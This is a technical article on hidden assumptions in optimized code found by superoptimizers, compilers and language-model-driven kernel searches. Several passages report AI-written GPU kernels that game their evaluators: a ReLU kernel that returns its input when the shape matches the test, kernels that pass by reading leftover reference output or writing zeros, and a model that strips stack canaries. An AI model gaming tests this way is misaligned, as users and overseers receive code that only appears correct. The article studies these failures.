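# Hidden Assumptions About Operating Conditions in Machine-Found Optimizations

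## What a hidden assumption is and how an optimized program acquires one

Program optimization means replacing a program with another that gives the same results but runs faster or takes up less space. Programmers do this by hand, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do it by rules people wrote in advance. A machine can also search for optimizations by generating many variants, measuring them and keeping the best. Superoptimizers search this way for the fastest or shortest machine code equivalent to a given piece. Evolutionary algorithms have searched for electronic circuits, and in the newest systems a large language model proposes the variants.

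A *hidden assumption* is a condition that a program or circuit depends on, that no documentation states and no code checks, and that happened to hold during evaluation. Some of what these searches find works only for one matrix size, for numbers that are never negative, or on one model of chip. The search doesn't reveal this because the same conditions held in every round.

### The search loop

A search starts from a *reference program*, the original or the specification that the result has to match, and proposes *candidates* to replace it. An *evaluator*, which may consist of tests, timings or proofs, scores each candidate and decides whether to accept it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a function that maps any proposed solution to one or more numbers. Language models edit earlier programs, and the system scores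 each edited version with the function and stores the results in a database that it uses to build later prompts. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies the same loop to GPU kernels, functions that many threads run in parallel on a graphics processor. Its reference is a fixed module in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and its score combines compilation, correctness and speedup.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, writes out a minimal loop whose arithmetic shows where hidden assumptions come from. The loop holds one kernel at a time. In each round a language model proposes a revision, which takes over only if its score is strictly higher. The score of a kernel κ is

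$$S(\kappa) = \left(\prod_{\sigma \in \Sigma} f(\kappa,\sigma)\right)^{1/|\Sigma|} \prod_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \chi(\kappa,\sigma)$$

where Σ is the list of configurations on which the evaluator runs the kernel. For each configuration σ, f is the kernel's throughput as a fraction of the most that the hardware can sustain, and χ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A single wrong answer within Σ brings the whole score to zero. A wrong answer outside Σ costs nothing, because no term of the formula refers to it. So a revision that gains one per cent on Σ and ruins the kernel everywhere else will replace its predecessor. Nobody has to intend this, and Gallego did not ask any of the three models in the study to game the test.

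### Three sets of conditions

An *operating condition* is any fact about the inputs, the configuration, the hardware or the surroundings that holds while a program or circuit runs. Three sets of them are enough to define the problem:

- *E*, the conditions under which the candidate and the reference agree;
- *T*, the conditions that the evaluator covers;
- *U*, the conditions that arise in actual use.

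A sound evaluator accepts a candidate only if *T* lies within *E*. The user needs *U* to lie within *E*, which is a different requirement. A hidden assumption does harm when

$$T \subseteq E \quad \text{but} \quad U \not\subseteq E.$$

An assumption can also remain in a program for years without causing problems, as long as *U* stays inside *E*. Running the program on a new chip or loading a larger file can take *U* outside *E*, and the assumption can then cause a failure.

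A *precondition* is a stated condition that guarantees the candidate matches the reference, so it covers some part of *E*. The *weakest precondition* covers all of *E*. A narrower precondition excludes cases where the optimization would have worked.

Agreement needs a definition. Integer programs can match bit for bit. With floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation to real numbers, rounding depends on the order of the additions, so evaluators accept results within some tolerance. If that tolerance is looser than users would accept, *E* looks too large.

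Evaluators differ widely in how much *T* covers. A few fixed tests cover only a few points, while *fuzzing*, testing with many automatically generated inputs, covers more. *Equivalence checking* proves that two programs give the same result on every permitted input, but only for the proof's model of the machine. One can also draw *T* from *U*. Novikov and colleagues did this when they used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the hardware. They collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, used half in the search, and kept the other half to test how generally the rule applied. With the resulting rule, the kernels ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed.

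### A worked example: matrix multiplication

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, print a textbook matrix multiplication of sixteen lines. No search produced it, but it has exactly the kind of defect that a search can leave in place. The program multiplies an M×K matrix A by a K×N matrix B, puts the result in an M×N matrix C, and gives each cell of C a thread of its own. GPU threads run in blocks. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* puts the limit at 1,024 threads per block on current GPUs, so the program has to work out how many blocks to launch. It does this in one line:

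`int nblks = M * N / 1024;`

Each thread computes its index in the whole launch, counting from zero. It divides that index by N to get a row and takes the remainder as the column. Then it adds up K products and writes the sum to that cell. The line above causes a problem because C++ drops the fraction when it divides one integer by another.

| Size of C | Cells | Blocks launched | Cells written | Cells left unwritten |
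|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 4096 | 16,777,216 | 16,384 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| 4095 × 4095 | 16,769,025 | 16,376 | 16,769,024 | 1 |
| 1000 × 1000 | 1,000,000 | 976 | 999,424 | 576 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 9 | 9,216 | 784 |
| 31 × 31 | 961 | 0 | 0 | 961 |

At 4096×4096 the division is exact and every cell gets its value. At 100×100 the quotient is about 9.77, and the program launches 9 blocks, or 9,216 threads. The last thread writes row 92, column 15 (counting from zero). The program reports no error, but the remaining 784 cells (84 in that row and 700 in the seven rows below it) keep whatever the memory held before.

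For square matrices, the division is exact only when the side is a multiple of 32, as it is for 128 of the sizes from 1 to 4096. Those 128 include 64, 256 and 1024, the round numbers that programmers use in tests. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks for machine-written GPU kernels, tests its square matrix multiplication only at 4096. For that task, *T* contains a single size, which lies in *E* with respect to the division.

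An easy fix is to round the division up and have surplus threads stop before they write anything. The kernel receives N and K but not M, so it would need M as an extra argument to know where the matrix ends. The fix adds only about one comparison per thread, so the assumption saves almost no time. It is an oversight that doesn't show up at the tested size.

Martínez and Sorensen list three further conditions that the code needs but does not state. First, the matrices must already be in GPU memory. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, uses the same pointer type for GPU and CPU memory, so the type does not show whether they are. Second, the dimensions passed to the program must be correct. Third, the matrices must be stored row by row without padding. If A is stored column by column, the kernel multiplies the wrong numbers, again without reporting an error. Their list is not exhaustive. A square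 matrix with 46,368 rows satisfies the divisibility rule but still breaks the program, because M×N exceeds the largest value of a 32-bit integer. In C++ that overflow is *undefined behaviour*, which means that the language standard does not define the result and a compiler may assume the overflow never happens.

NVIDIA's guide contains an example with the same fault, a matrix addition that uses blocks of 16 by 16 threads and rounds the number of blocks down. At 100×100, it launches 6 by 6 blocks, which cover 96×96 cells and again leave 784 unwritten, this time in strips along two edges. But the guide states that the example assumes even divisibility, so a programmer who reads it can meet that condition even though the code doesn't enforce it.

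### What an assumption can concern

Some assumptions concern *input values*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's standard test draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel, with a measured speedup of 374×, that returns the input unchanged if its shape matches the one in the test.

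Another GPT-5.5 kernel in the same study computes cumulative products along rows of 32,768 numbers. It fills the output with zeros in advance and stops processing a row once the running product has shrunk to exactly zero, which happens within about 150 steps when the numbers are below 1. Zhang and colleagues class this as a hack, but that is debatable, at least for correctness. A product that has reached zero stays zero whatever finite numbers follow, so only a later infinity or NaN ("not a number") would make the result wrong. The kernel would probably be slower on other inputs, since it would have to work through whole rows.

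These shortcuts seem to come partly from the prompt, which contained the code that generates the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues withheld that code and the exact dimensions for four problems, including the cumulative product, and the regenerated kernels no longer contained the shortcuts.

*Configuration* covers the shape of the data, the number format and the parameters of a call. The matrix example is in this category. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes kernels with built-in assumptions about block size that pass tests at the chosen shape but fail at others. It also says that tests that specify 32-bit numbers rarely try the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16.

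An optimized program can also depend on its *environment*, which includes the hardware, the timing of events, the state of memory and, for physical circuits, the temperature. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a kernel can read past the end of its input and still pass when tested on its own, because the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible. Inside a full model, where memory is arranged differently, the same read can reach forbidden memory and crash the program. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a short piece of code in which 64 threads read a 48-element array in the fast memory that a block of threads shares. The code ran without error on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell), but nothing guarantees that the extra reads will be harmless on later hardware.

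Varying a program's arguments does not test its environmental assumptions, because those assumptions concern conditions outside the arguments. A *guard* is a run-time check that uses the optimized version only when that version's precondition holds. A guard that inspects only the arguments cannot check environmental assumptions either.

The usual test for generated kernels can miss all these kinds of assumptions. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shrestha, 2026) describes the test as a few random inputs at one fixed shape. A kernel can pass it and still return a finite number where the true answer is infinite, break when the shape changes, or give different results from run to run.

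### Wrong results and lost speed

A candidate run outside its assumed conditions may give wrong results, or correct results slowly. Gallego's experiments contain both. In one task, a step of a cryptographic proof, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for the case where a parameter d equals 2, the only value in the tests, and the kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the one the search started from. Gallego then tried it on a *held-out configuration*, a setting withheld from the search and used only afterwards to test the winner. With d equal to 3 in that setting, the kernel gave correct results but ran at 0.90 times the original speed. The improvement did not *transfer*, meaning that it did not persist on the held-out configuration. Another kernel ran 36.5 times as fast as its starting point on the tested settings but gave wrong answers on the held-out one.

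A speedup can also disappear when the program runs in a different environment. Zeng and colleagues report an optimized convolution layer that was much faster than the original when they ran it alone, on newly allocated inputs that it had to load from main memory. In the complete model, the preceding layer had just produced its inputs, so they were still in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The original layer already benefited from that, and the model ran slower with the optimized layer than with the original.

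The three sets also apply to speed if *E* includes only the conditions under which the candidate agrees with the reference and runs at least as fast. However, a correctness test cannot detect a lost speedup, no matter how many inputs it tries, so someone has to time the program under other conditions. Sometimes the design of the search rules out one of the two failures, wrong results or lost speed. For example, AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing matrices sets only the sizes of the pieces and does not change the multiplication itself, so a bad choice can waste time but cannot corrupt the result.

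### Specialization, declared and undeclared

Users often want an optimized program to depend on its operating conditions. *Specialization* makes a program faster under some conditions by giving up speed or correctness under others, and much of the available speed comes from it. Sharma (2015) argues in *Conditionally correct superoptimization* that, for many applications, the best possible code is equivalent to the original only when the inputs meet certain preconditions. Sharma's superoptimizer often produced programs several times faster than those from production compilers.

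One kernel in Zhang and colleagues' study fuses a chain of operations over 64 channels and writes the number 64 into the code as the limit of a loop. This constant makes the kernel faster because the compiler can lay out all 64 repetitions in sequence and keep the intermediate values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. If the limit were a variable, the compiler could not unroll the loop that way and might have to move values to slower memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but if given more than 64 channels, it would silently ignore the extra ones.

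Zhang and colleagues used two language models as judges, and both flagged this kernel as a hack. The researchers overruled them after manual review, because the task specified 64 channels and a human CUDA engineer would do the same. That seems right for the benchmark, where the condition is written in the task file. But if someone copies the kernel into a library without the task file, the same line of code contains a hidden assumption.

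AlphaEvolve's work on attention, the central operation of most language models, is an example of declared specialization. Novikov and colleagues had the system optimize compiler-generated code for a single configuration, taken from a heavily used model. They checked each change against the unmodified code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs. Specializing the code did no harm because the intended *U* was just as narrow.

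Some candidates pass the evaluation without doing the required computation. Martínez and Sorensen describe a known KernelBench trick in which a kernel computes nothing and the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer. They also show that a kernel can pass the benchmark's softmax task by writing only zeros. Softmax turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row in the task has 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so no correct fraction exceeds about 0.000007, and zeros fall within the tolerance of 0.0001.

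Unlike these candidates, specialized programs state their preconditions. The fused kernel would be useful if it were labeled "for 64 channels." A label would not make the kernel that computes nothing useful, because its precondition is that the answer is already in memory, and outside the evaluator that is never true when anyone needs the answer. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel is a borderline case. It is correct whenever no input is negative, but a user who could guarantee that would not need ReLU.

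## Superoptimizers: from passing tests to stated preconditions

The people who write a compiler's optimization rules also work out when each rule applies. A *superoptimizer*, which searches for the fastest or shortest equivalent of a given program, can produce code nobody has seen before, so the equivalence check has to reveal any condition the code needs. The best-known early superoptimizer relied on tests and a human reader. Its successors added mathematical proofs, at first that the two programs were equivalent on every input and later that they were equivalent under a stated condition. Some recent work with language models has gone back to tests because the programs are too complicated for the provers.

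### Massalin's superoptimizer

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described the tool that gave the field its name. The tool took a short machine-code program for the Motorola 68020 processor and tried every sequence of instructions from a chosen list, shortest first, until it found one that computed the same function.

The hard part was deciding whether two programs compute the same function. Massalin's first version turned each program into a formula of Boolean logic and compared the formulas term by term, which amounts to a proof. It tested about 40 programs per second and could only search programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then switched to a "probabilistic test", which runs the candidate on a few inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference program. This version tested 50,000 programs per second and could reach programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

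Massalin picked the inputs by hand so that a random program would probably fail on the first or second. For the sign function, which returns −1, 0 or 1 for a negative number, zero or a positive number, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These eliminate programs that always return the same answer, return answers of only one sign, or return the input itself. Programs that passed then ran on every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Finally, Massalin checked the program's logic by reading it, which was feasible because the programs were only 4 to 13 instructions long.

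A C compiler of the time turned the sign function into nine instructions, and Massalin estimated that a clever programmer could do it in six. The search found a four-instruction version with no conditional jump. The input x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. Each instruction sets the carry, a one-bit flag, for the next.

| Instruction | What it computes | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
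|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 + d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

According to Massalin's explanation, the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 is not zero. The one exception is −2,147,483,648, the most negative 32-bit integer. Doubling it gives zero and a carry because the true result doesn't fit into 32 bits, so d0 is zero at the third instruction even though x was negative. The program still returns −1, because the second instruction leaves the carry set, and subtracting that carry from zero sets it again. The program is correct for all 4,294,967,296 inputs, but the 2,049 test values don't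 include −2,147,483,648 and the explanation doesn't cover it.

A small change makes the program wrong, but it still passes the same tests. The 68020 has versions of the first and third instructions that work only on the lower 16 bits of d0, and with these the program computes the sign of those 16 bits. Every number from −1024 to 1024 fits into 16 bits, so the program passes every test, but it returns −1 for x = 40,000 and 0 for x = 65,536. Its hidden assumption is that x lies between −32,768 and 32,767. The faulty program is as long as the correct one. If it had been shorter, the search would have found it first and stopped, and only the human reader could have caught the error.

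Tests can also miss conditions unrelated to x. Massalin's program works whatever d1 held beforehand, because the second instruction subtracts d1 from itself. If every test started with d1 at zero, a candidate that works only in that case would also pass. Programs that use pointers are even harder to test, since a pointer can refer to any location in memory, and Massalin called the results of the probabilistic test on them inconclusive.

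Massalin had "yet to find an incorrect program" among the results but did not say how many programs had been inspected. Some such results went into wide use. Cox's 2008 post, also titled *Superoptimizer*, mentions that Granlund and Kenner used a superoptimizer to remove branches from the code that gcc produces. In *Denali*, Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) objected that a program can pass Massalin's tests without being correct, and set out to generate machine code with an automatic theorem prover instead.

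### STOKE: tests during the search and a proof afterwards

STOKE, a superoptimizer that researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2013, combines tests with proofs. It works on code for x86-64 processors, which have nearly 400 kinds of instruction, some with more than 20 variants. Massalin had restricted the list to between 10 and 15, and enumeration would not have scaled to so many. STOKE samples programs at random instead, guided by a cost function. For a reference program P and a candidate R, the cost is

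$$\text{cost}(R) = \text{eq}(R,P) + \text{perf}(R,P)$$

The term perf estimates the running time from the instructions' typical delays. The term eq is zero if R matches P and positive otherwise.

In each step STOKE makes a random change to the current program. It may swap two instructions, replace one, or alter only an instruction's operation or one of its operands. It accepts the new program R* with probability

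$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(\text{cost}(R^*) - \text{cost}(R))}\right)$$

where β is a constant. An improvement always goes through, and a change for the worse sometimes does. This technique, *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampling, lets the search pass through slower and even incorrect programs on its way to better ones.

Proving equivalence at every step would take far too long. Provers could handle well under 1,000 candidates a second, while STOKE could run between 1 and 10 million tests a second. So STOKE first runs each candidate on 32 test cases and counts the output bits that differ from the reference program's, with penalties for crashes and for reading undefined memory. It calls the prover only when the count is zero. The prover translates both programs into formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Here, those values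 would describe a starting state from which the two programs give different results. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the test cases, which raises the count for every later candidate with the same fault.

STOKE's best-known result is a kernel for Montgomery multiplication, a step in the RSA encryption code of the OpenSSL library. The kernel needs the 128-bit product of two 64-bit numbers. At its highest optimization setting, gcc built this product from four multiplications. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that moves the inputs into the registers used by a single hardware instruction that computes the product. It was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than gcc's code, and slightly faster than the assembly that experts had written for OpenSSL. One of its instructions is a move whose only purpose is to clear the upper half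 of a register. A person checking the program by reading it, as Massalin did, might well think that instruction was unnecessary.

STOKE's proof covers every input value, but it compares only the outputs that the surrounding code will use. It also assumes that the program accesses its stack (the memory for local variables) only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. The original version could not handle loops.

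### Code for a chosen range and precision

A later version of STOKE optimizes floating-point code, where users often don't need exact agreement. The user chooses a range of inputs and a tolerated error, and the search can drop any work that these choices make unnecessary. For example, an exponential function that receives only numbers between −1 and 0 doesn't need code to handle overflow, and it needs fewer terms for four correct digits than for sixteen. STOKE measures the error in *units in the last place*, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers around the size of the result.

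This specialization is declared, since the user has set both conditions. The developers obtained reduced-precision versions of functions in Intel's handwritten numeric library, which ran up to six times faster than the originals. Whole applications that could tolerate the loss of precision ran more than 30% faster.

Provers could not handle most of these optimizations, so the developers ran another random search, this time over inputs, to look for the largest error. Such a search can show that a program exceeds the tolerated error, but it can't show in any finite time that the program never does.

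In *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Schaap (2022) tried this version on small C programs with randomly generated test cases. One program was a sign function for floating-point numbers. STOKE rewrote it in all five runs, and every rewrite was wrong at zero, where one returned −1 and the other four returned 1. Only two of the 2^64 bit patterns for such a number represent zero, so a generator that draws patterns at random will almost never test it. Massalin had put zero second on the list. The rewrites were also not measurably faster than the original code.

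Another program added up evenly spaced values, with the number of steps as one of its arguments. STOKE found a rewrite only once, and that rewrite could run forever. Schaap blames floating-point rounding, since adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. The assembly printed in the thesis suggests a simpler cause, which is that the loop, once entered, ends only if the number of steps is exactly 1. When the number is zero or negative, the rewrite skips the loop and correctly returns zero, so it would pass any set of tests in which the random step counts were all zero or less.

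### Equivalence under a condition

Sharma and three colleagues at Stanford took up the problem of code that is correct only for some inputs, and made the condition part of what the superoptimizer proves. Such conditions matter because an optimizer often has too little information about the inputs that a piece of code will receive. Take a loop that adds 1 to each element of an array x and stores the results in an array y:

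`for (i = 0; i < n; i++) y[i] = x[i] + 1;`

Most processors can load, add and store four numbers at once, and a loop that does so is faster. It gives the same results as the original loop if the arrays are separate. But suppose that y starts at the second element of x, and that all the elements are zero. The original loop writes a 1, reads it back in the next iteration, writes a 2, and continues with 3 and 4. The faster loop reads four zeros before it writes anything, so it writes 1, 1, 1, 1.

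Perhaps no caller ever passes overlapping arrays, but nothing in the loop guarantees that. A superoptimizer that demands equivalence on every input has to reject the faster loop. One that relies on tests with separate arrays will accept it and leave no record of the condition. Sharma's approach is to look for a condition C and prove

$$\forall x:\; C(x) \Rightarrow P(x) = R(x)$$

The formula alone is too easy to satisfy, because any two programs are "equivalent" under a condition that no input meets. Sharma therefore describes the main challenge as finding non-trivial, useful conditions and then proving the equivalence when the programs contain loops.

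Loops are difficult because a solver can't go through every possible number of repetitions. The standard remedy is an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every round. In the example, one round of the faster loop does the work of four rounds of the original. A suitable invariant is that, after each such step, both programs have reached the same index and hold the same values in memory. If the solver can show that one step preserves this, it follows for any number of steps. The attempt fails when the arrays may overlap, and it succeeds under the condition that they don't. (The faster loop also needs n to be a multiple of four, or some extra code for the remainder.)

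A person or a tool has to supply the invariant, and tests can help find it. One extension of STOKE to loops runs both programs on test cases, guesses invariants from the values it observes, and then tries to use them to prove the programs equivalent. A bad guess can make the proof fail but can't cause an incorrect program to be accepted. Sharma's method combines testing and solvers with *abstract interpretation*, which computes with sets of values instead of single values to derive facts that hold in every run, such as "i is never negative".

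The severalfold speedups over production compilers that Sharma reports therefore came from a tool that proves under what conditions its code is correct. If the caller can't be sure that a condition always holds, the code needs a guard to check it. The optimization then helps only if the guard takes less time than the faster code saves. This is easy to achieve when the guard checks whether arrays overlap, which takes two address comparisons, and much harder when it must check a condition on every element.

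### Souper and facts from the surrounding code

A superoptimizer can also take its conditions from the program that contains the code. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, which works inside LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Souper picks out a fragment that computes an integer and collects facts that must hold whenever the fragment runs. If the fragment is in an `if` branch that runs only when x is less than y, Souper records "x is less than y" as a *path condition*.

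One example is a fragment that computes whether a number a equals x and differs from y. In general this takes two comparisons. Under the path condition that x is less than y, a number equal to x can't also equal y, so Souper removes the second comparison. The shorter version would be wrong where x and y can be equal.

Facts from different branches can also matter after the branches rejoin. In another example, a function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number whose remainder after division by 4 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. It then returns the sum's remainder after division by 4, which is always 3. To prove this, Souper must match each remainder with the number added, but no single path condition applies by the end of the function. Souper therefore records six facts, keeping those for each incoming branch separate, and replaces the calculation with the constant 3.

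A path condition works like a guard the programmer has already written. The program compares x with y anyway, and it reaches the shortened code only if the comparison has the required result. The guard works as long as the rewrite stays at that point in the program. Souper caches results for reuse, but it indexes each one by both the code fragment and its path conditions, so it doesn't apply the rewrite where those conditions are missing.

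Souper has to rediscover an optimization for every bit width and constant. To turn such a finding into a general rule, someone has to establish when the general form is valid. For Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler, Sasnauskas and colleagues generalized 40 of Souper's findings by hand and checked each with a separate verifier. According to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), manual testing cannot reliably catch incorrect preconditions, and LLVM's developers rely on a verifier to catch them.

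Souper's proofs have failed in practice for reasons outside the fragment. It assumes by default that programs never execute undefined behaviour, and several programs in SPEC, a standard benchmark suite, misbehaved after optimization until the developers switched that assumption off. In another case, a bug in the SMT solver produced an incorrect result. Equivalence alone may also be insufficient. *EPSO* (2025) presents a superoptimizer for BPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel. The kernel's verifier rejects programs that break its safety rules, so EPSO checks each candidate for safety before equivalence.

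These proofs take a lot of computing time. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) points out that in every sound superoptimizer the solver has to check each candidate, and Souper generates up to several hundred candidates per fragment. In *PrediPrune*, Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that compiling SPEC CPU 2017 with Souper took about 37 hours, even with all the programs compiling in parallel. They trained a classifier to discard candidates that would probably fail the proof, and together with an existing filter it cut compilation time by 51%. The classifier may discard a good optimization by mistake, but it can't let in a wrong one, because the solver still checks every remaining candidate.

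### Language models as superoptimizers

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave language models a harder task than any of these tools had attempted. They compiled 8,072 C programs from programming contests with gcc at its highest optimization setting and asked models to make the resulting assembly faster. The programs average 130 lines and contain loops, whereas earlier collections had loop-free programs of 2 to 15 instructions. Existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle such control flow, so Wei and colleagues used tests to check correctness, with an average of about nine per program.

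Of the 23 models they compared, Claude Opus 4 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43×. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was zero for a program that failed any test and the measured speedup for one that passed them all. Training raised the share of programs that passed from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. As with the scoring formula in Gallego's kernel search, the reward is the same for a program that is correct everywhere and one that is correct only on the tests.

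The tests executed 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs, and Wei and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk of undetected errors. It does so mainly for errors that sit on a particular line. The faulty 16-bit version of Massalin's program has no branches, so a single test executes all of it, even if it doesn't expose the fault.

Their analysis of what Claude Opus 4 changed shows a likely hidden assumption. They looked at the best of eight attempts at each program, and in roughly a quarter of those that passed, the model had removed the *stack canary*, a secret value that the compiler places between a function's local data and its return address. The program checks this value before the function returns and aborts if something has overwritten it, which is a sign that an input has run past the end of a buffer. Without the check the program does less work, and every test still passes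 because no test overruns a buffer. Removing the check hardly matters for a contest program whose inputs have known limits, but in a program that reads data from strangers, the check is there to stop an attack.

A proof might not catch this either. Writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour in C, so the C source gives a checker no required result to compare with the new assembly's. A checker would detect the difference only if it compared the new assembly with gcc's and modelled the overrun.

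Another change that Wei and colleagues present as a success replaces a loop that counts the 1-bits in a number with a single instruction, `popcnt`. The original x86-64 instruction set doesn't include `popcnt`, and gcc by default avoids instructions that the target processor may lack. The rewrite therefore assumes a processor that has it. Nearly every PC of the past fifteen years does, so the assumption will probably never cause trouble, but running more tests on the same machine could not have revealed it.

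### How often a tested candidate is wrong

Of Claude Opus 4's 200 programs in the evaluation, 180 compiled and 103 passed the tests, which leaves 77 that compiled but failed at least one test. Wei and colleagues gave failed programs a nominal speedup of 1, so it is not clear how many of the 77 would have been faster. More importantly, the evaluator caught these errors. A hidden assumption would be among the 103 programs that passed, and there is no figure for how many of those contain one. The quarter without a stack canary comes from the best-of-eight attempts, which are a different set of outputs.

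After training, the small model did much better on the same count, with 192 programs compiling and 190 passing. This is good evidence that it made fewer gross errors, but weak evidence about hidden assumptions, because training rewarded nothing beyond the tests.

Superoptimizers with a solver could supply the missing rate of wrong candidates, since they already try to prove correct each candidate that passes the tests. However, a failed proof is routine, and they add the counterexample to the tests and continue searching. STOKE's developers say only that it takes few failed proofs to arrive at tests that predict correctness well. That fits with Massalin's clean record, and Schaap's five failures out of five need not contradict either. Massalin chose awkward inputs by hand and STOKE's solver supplies them automatically, while Schaap's random generator apparently never produced a zero. The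 rate of wrong candidates seems to depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the search method, so a figure from one superoptimizer would not apply to another with different tests.

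## Compilers that assume undefined behaviour never happens

Souper had problems with the SPEC benchmarks because it assumed that programs never execute undefined behaviour. Ordinary compilers assume this too. The C and C++ standards leave hundreds of cases undefined, including reading through a null pointer, dividing by zero, and adding two signed integers (the kind that can be negative) whose sum doesn't fit in the result type. A compiler only has to preserve a program's behaviour in the defined cases.

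In *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, Popescu and Lopes (2025) trace this freedom to the early years of C, when its designers wanted an operation such as an addition to compile to a single machine instruction on any processor. Processors gave different results in edge cases, and some still do. In *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2015) give the example of shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM and 1 on x86. Whichever result the standard required, some processors would need extra instructions to produce it.

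Compiler developers later found a second use for the undefined cases. A compiler may replace the test `a + b > a` with `b > 0`, which is equivalent for mathematical integers. The two tests can differ on a processor where an oversized sum wraps around to a negative number, but the language standard allows the replacement because signed overflow is undefined. Like the rewrites of Sharma's superoptimizer, such replacements are correct only under a condition. The superoptimizer had to find its condition, while a compiler takes one from the language standard and normally neither reports it nor adds code to check it.

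People design these optimizations and machines only apply them, so failures here are poor evidence of how often a search would pick up a bad assumption. The assumption isn't strictly hidden either, because the language standard states it for all programs, but nothing marks the lines of a particular program where it matters. The outcome can also surprise the designers, since many optimizations act on one another's results. According to Wang's lecture *undefined behavior*, gcc 4.9 turned on 203 of its 274 middle-stage passes at its usual release setting.

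### A deleted check in the Linux kernel

TUN is a Linux driver that lets an ordinary program act as a network device. In 2009 one of its functions, `tun_chr_poll`, contained these lines, where `tun` is a pointer that the function has just obtained and that can be null:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The programmer meant the function to return an error if `tun` was null. gcc removed that check by the following steps:

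1. The first line reads the field `sk` from the structure that `tun` points to. If `tun` is null, this read is undefined behaviour.
2. gcc assumes that undefined behaviour never happens, so it treats `tun` as non-null.
3. The condition `!tun` is true only for a null pointer, so gcc treats it as always false.
4. The `return` can then never run, and gcc deletes it together with the test.

The two statements were in the wrong order, which Wang and colleagues call a mild defect. A null pointer refers to address zero, which operating systems normally leave unmapped. The first line would then trigger a hardware exception, and the kernel would end the process before it reached the check. As long as address zero is unmapped, the function behaves the same with or without the check, so an ordinary test with a null pointer couldn't have revealed the deletion.

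On Linux, however, a program can ask the kernel to map memory at address zero, as Corbet (2009) explains in *Null pointers, one month later*. A kernel setting was meant to stop unprivileged programs from doing this, but systems running the security module SELinux let "unconfined" users map low memory anyway, and on many others an attacker could get around the setting through the sound server PulseAudio. Once the page was mapped, the first line of the function read data that the attacker had put there, and with the check gone, the function went on to use it. A local user could gain elevated privileges this way, but only if the misplaced line, the deleted check and the mapped page were all present.

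The flaw is identified as CVE-2009-1897. NVD's *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists kernels 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected, but only when compiled without the gcc option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2009-1897* page, a fix for another bug introduced the flaw. It also reached the beta of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5.4 but not the final release. The security researcher Brad Spengler disclosed it on July 16, 2009. Corbet writes that it was a problem for relatively few users because the affected kernel had not spread widely.

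### Multiplying 60,000 by 60,000

Wang's lecture uses a function from a processor emulator at Intel. The function takes two unsigned 16-bit numbers, `a` and `b`, stores their product in an unsigned 32-bit variable with the line `uint32_t c = a * b;`, and returns `c` as an unsigned 64-bit number.

The correct answer for 60,000 times 60,000 is 3,600,000,000, which fits into an unsigned 32-bit variable. The function returned 18,446,744,073,014,584,320 when compiled by gcc with optimization on.

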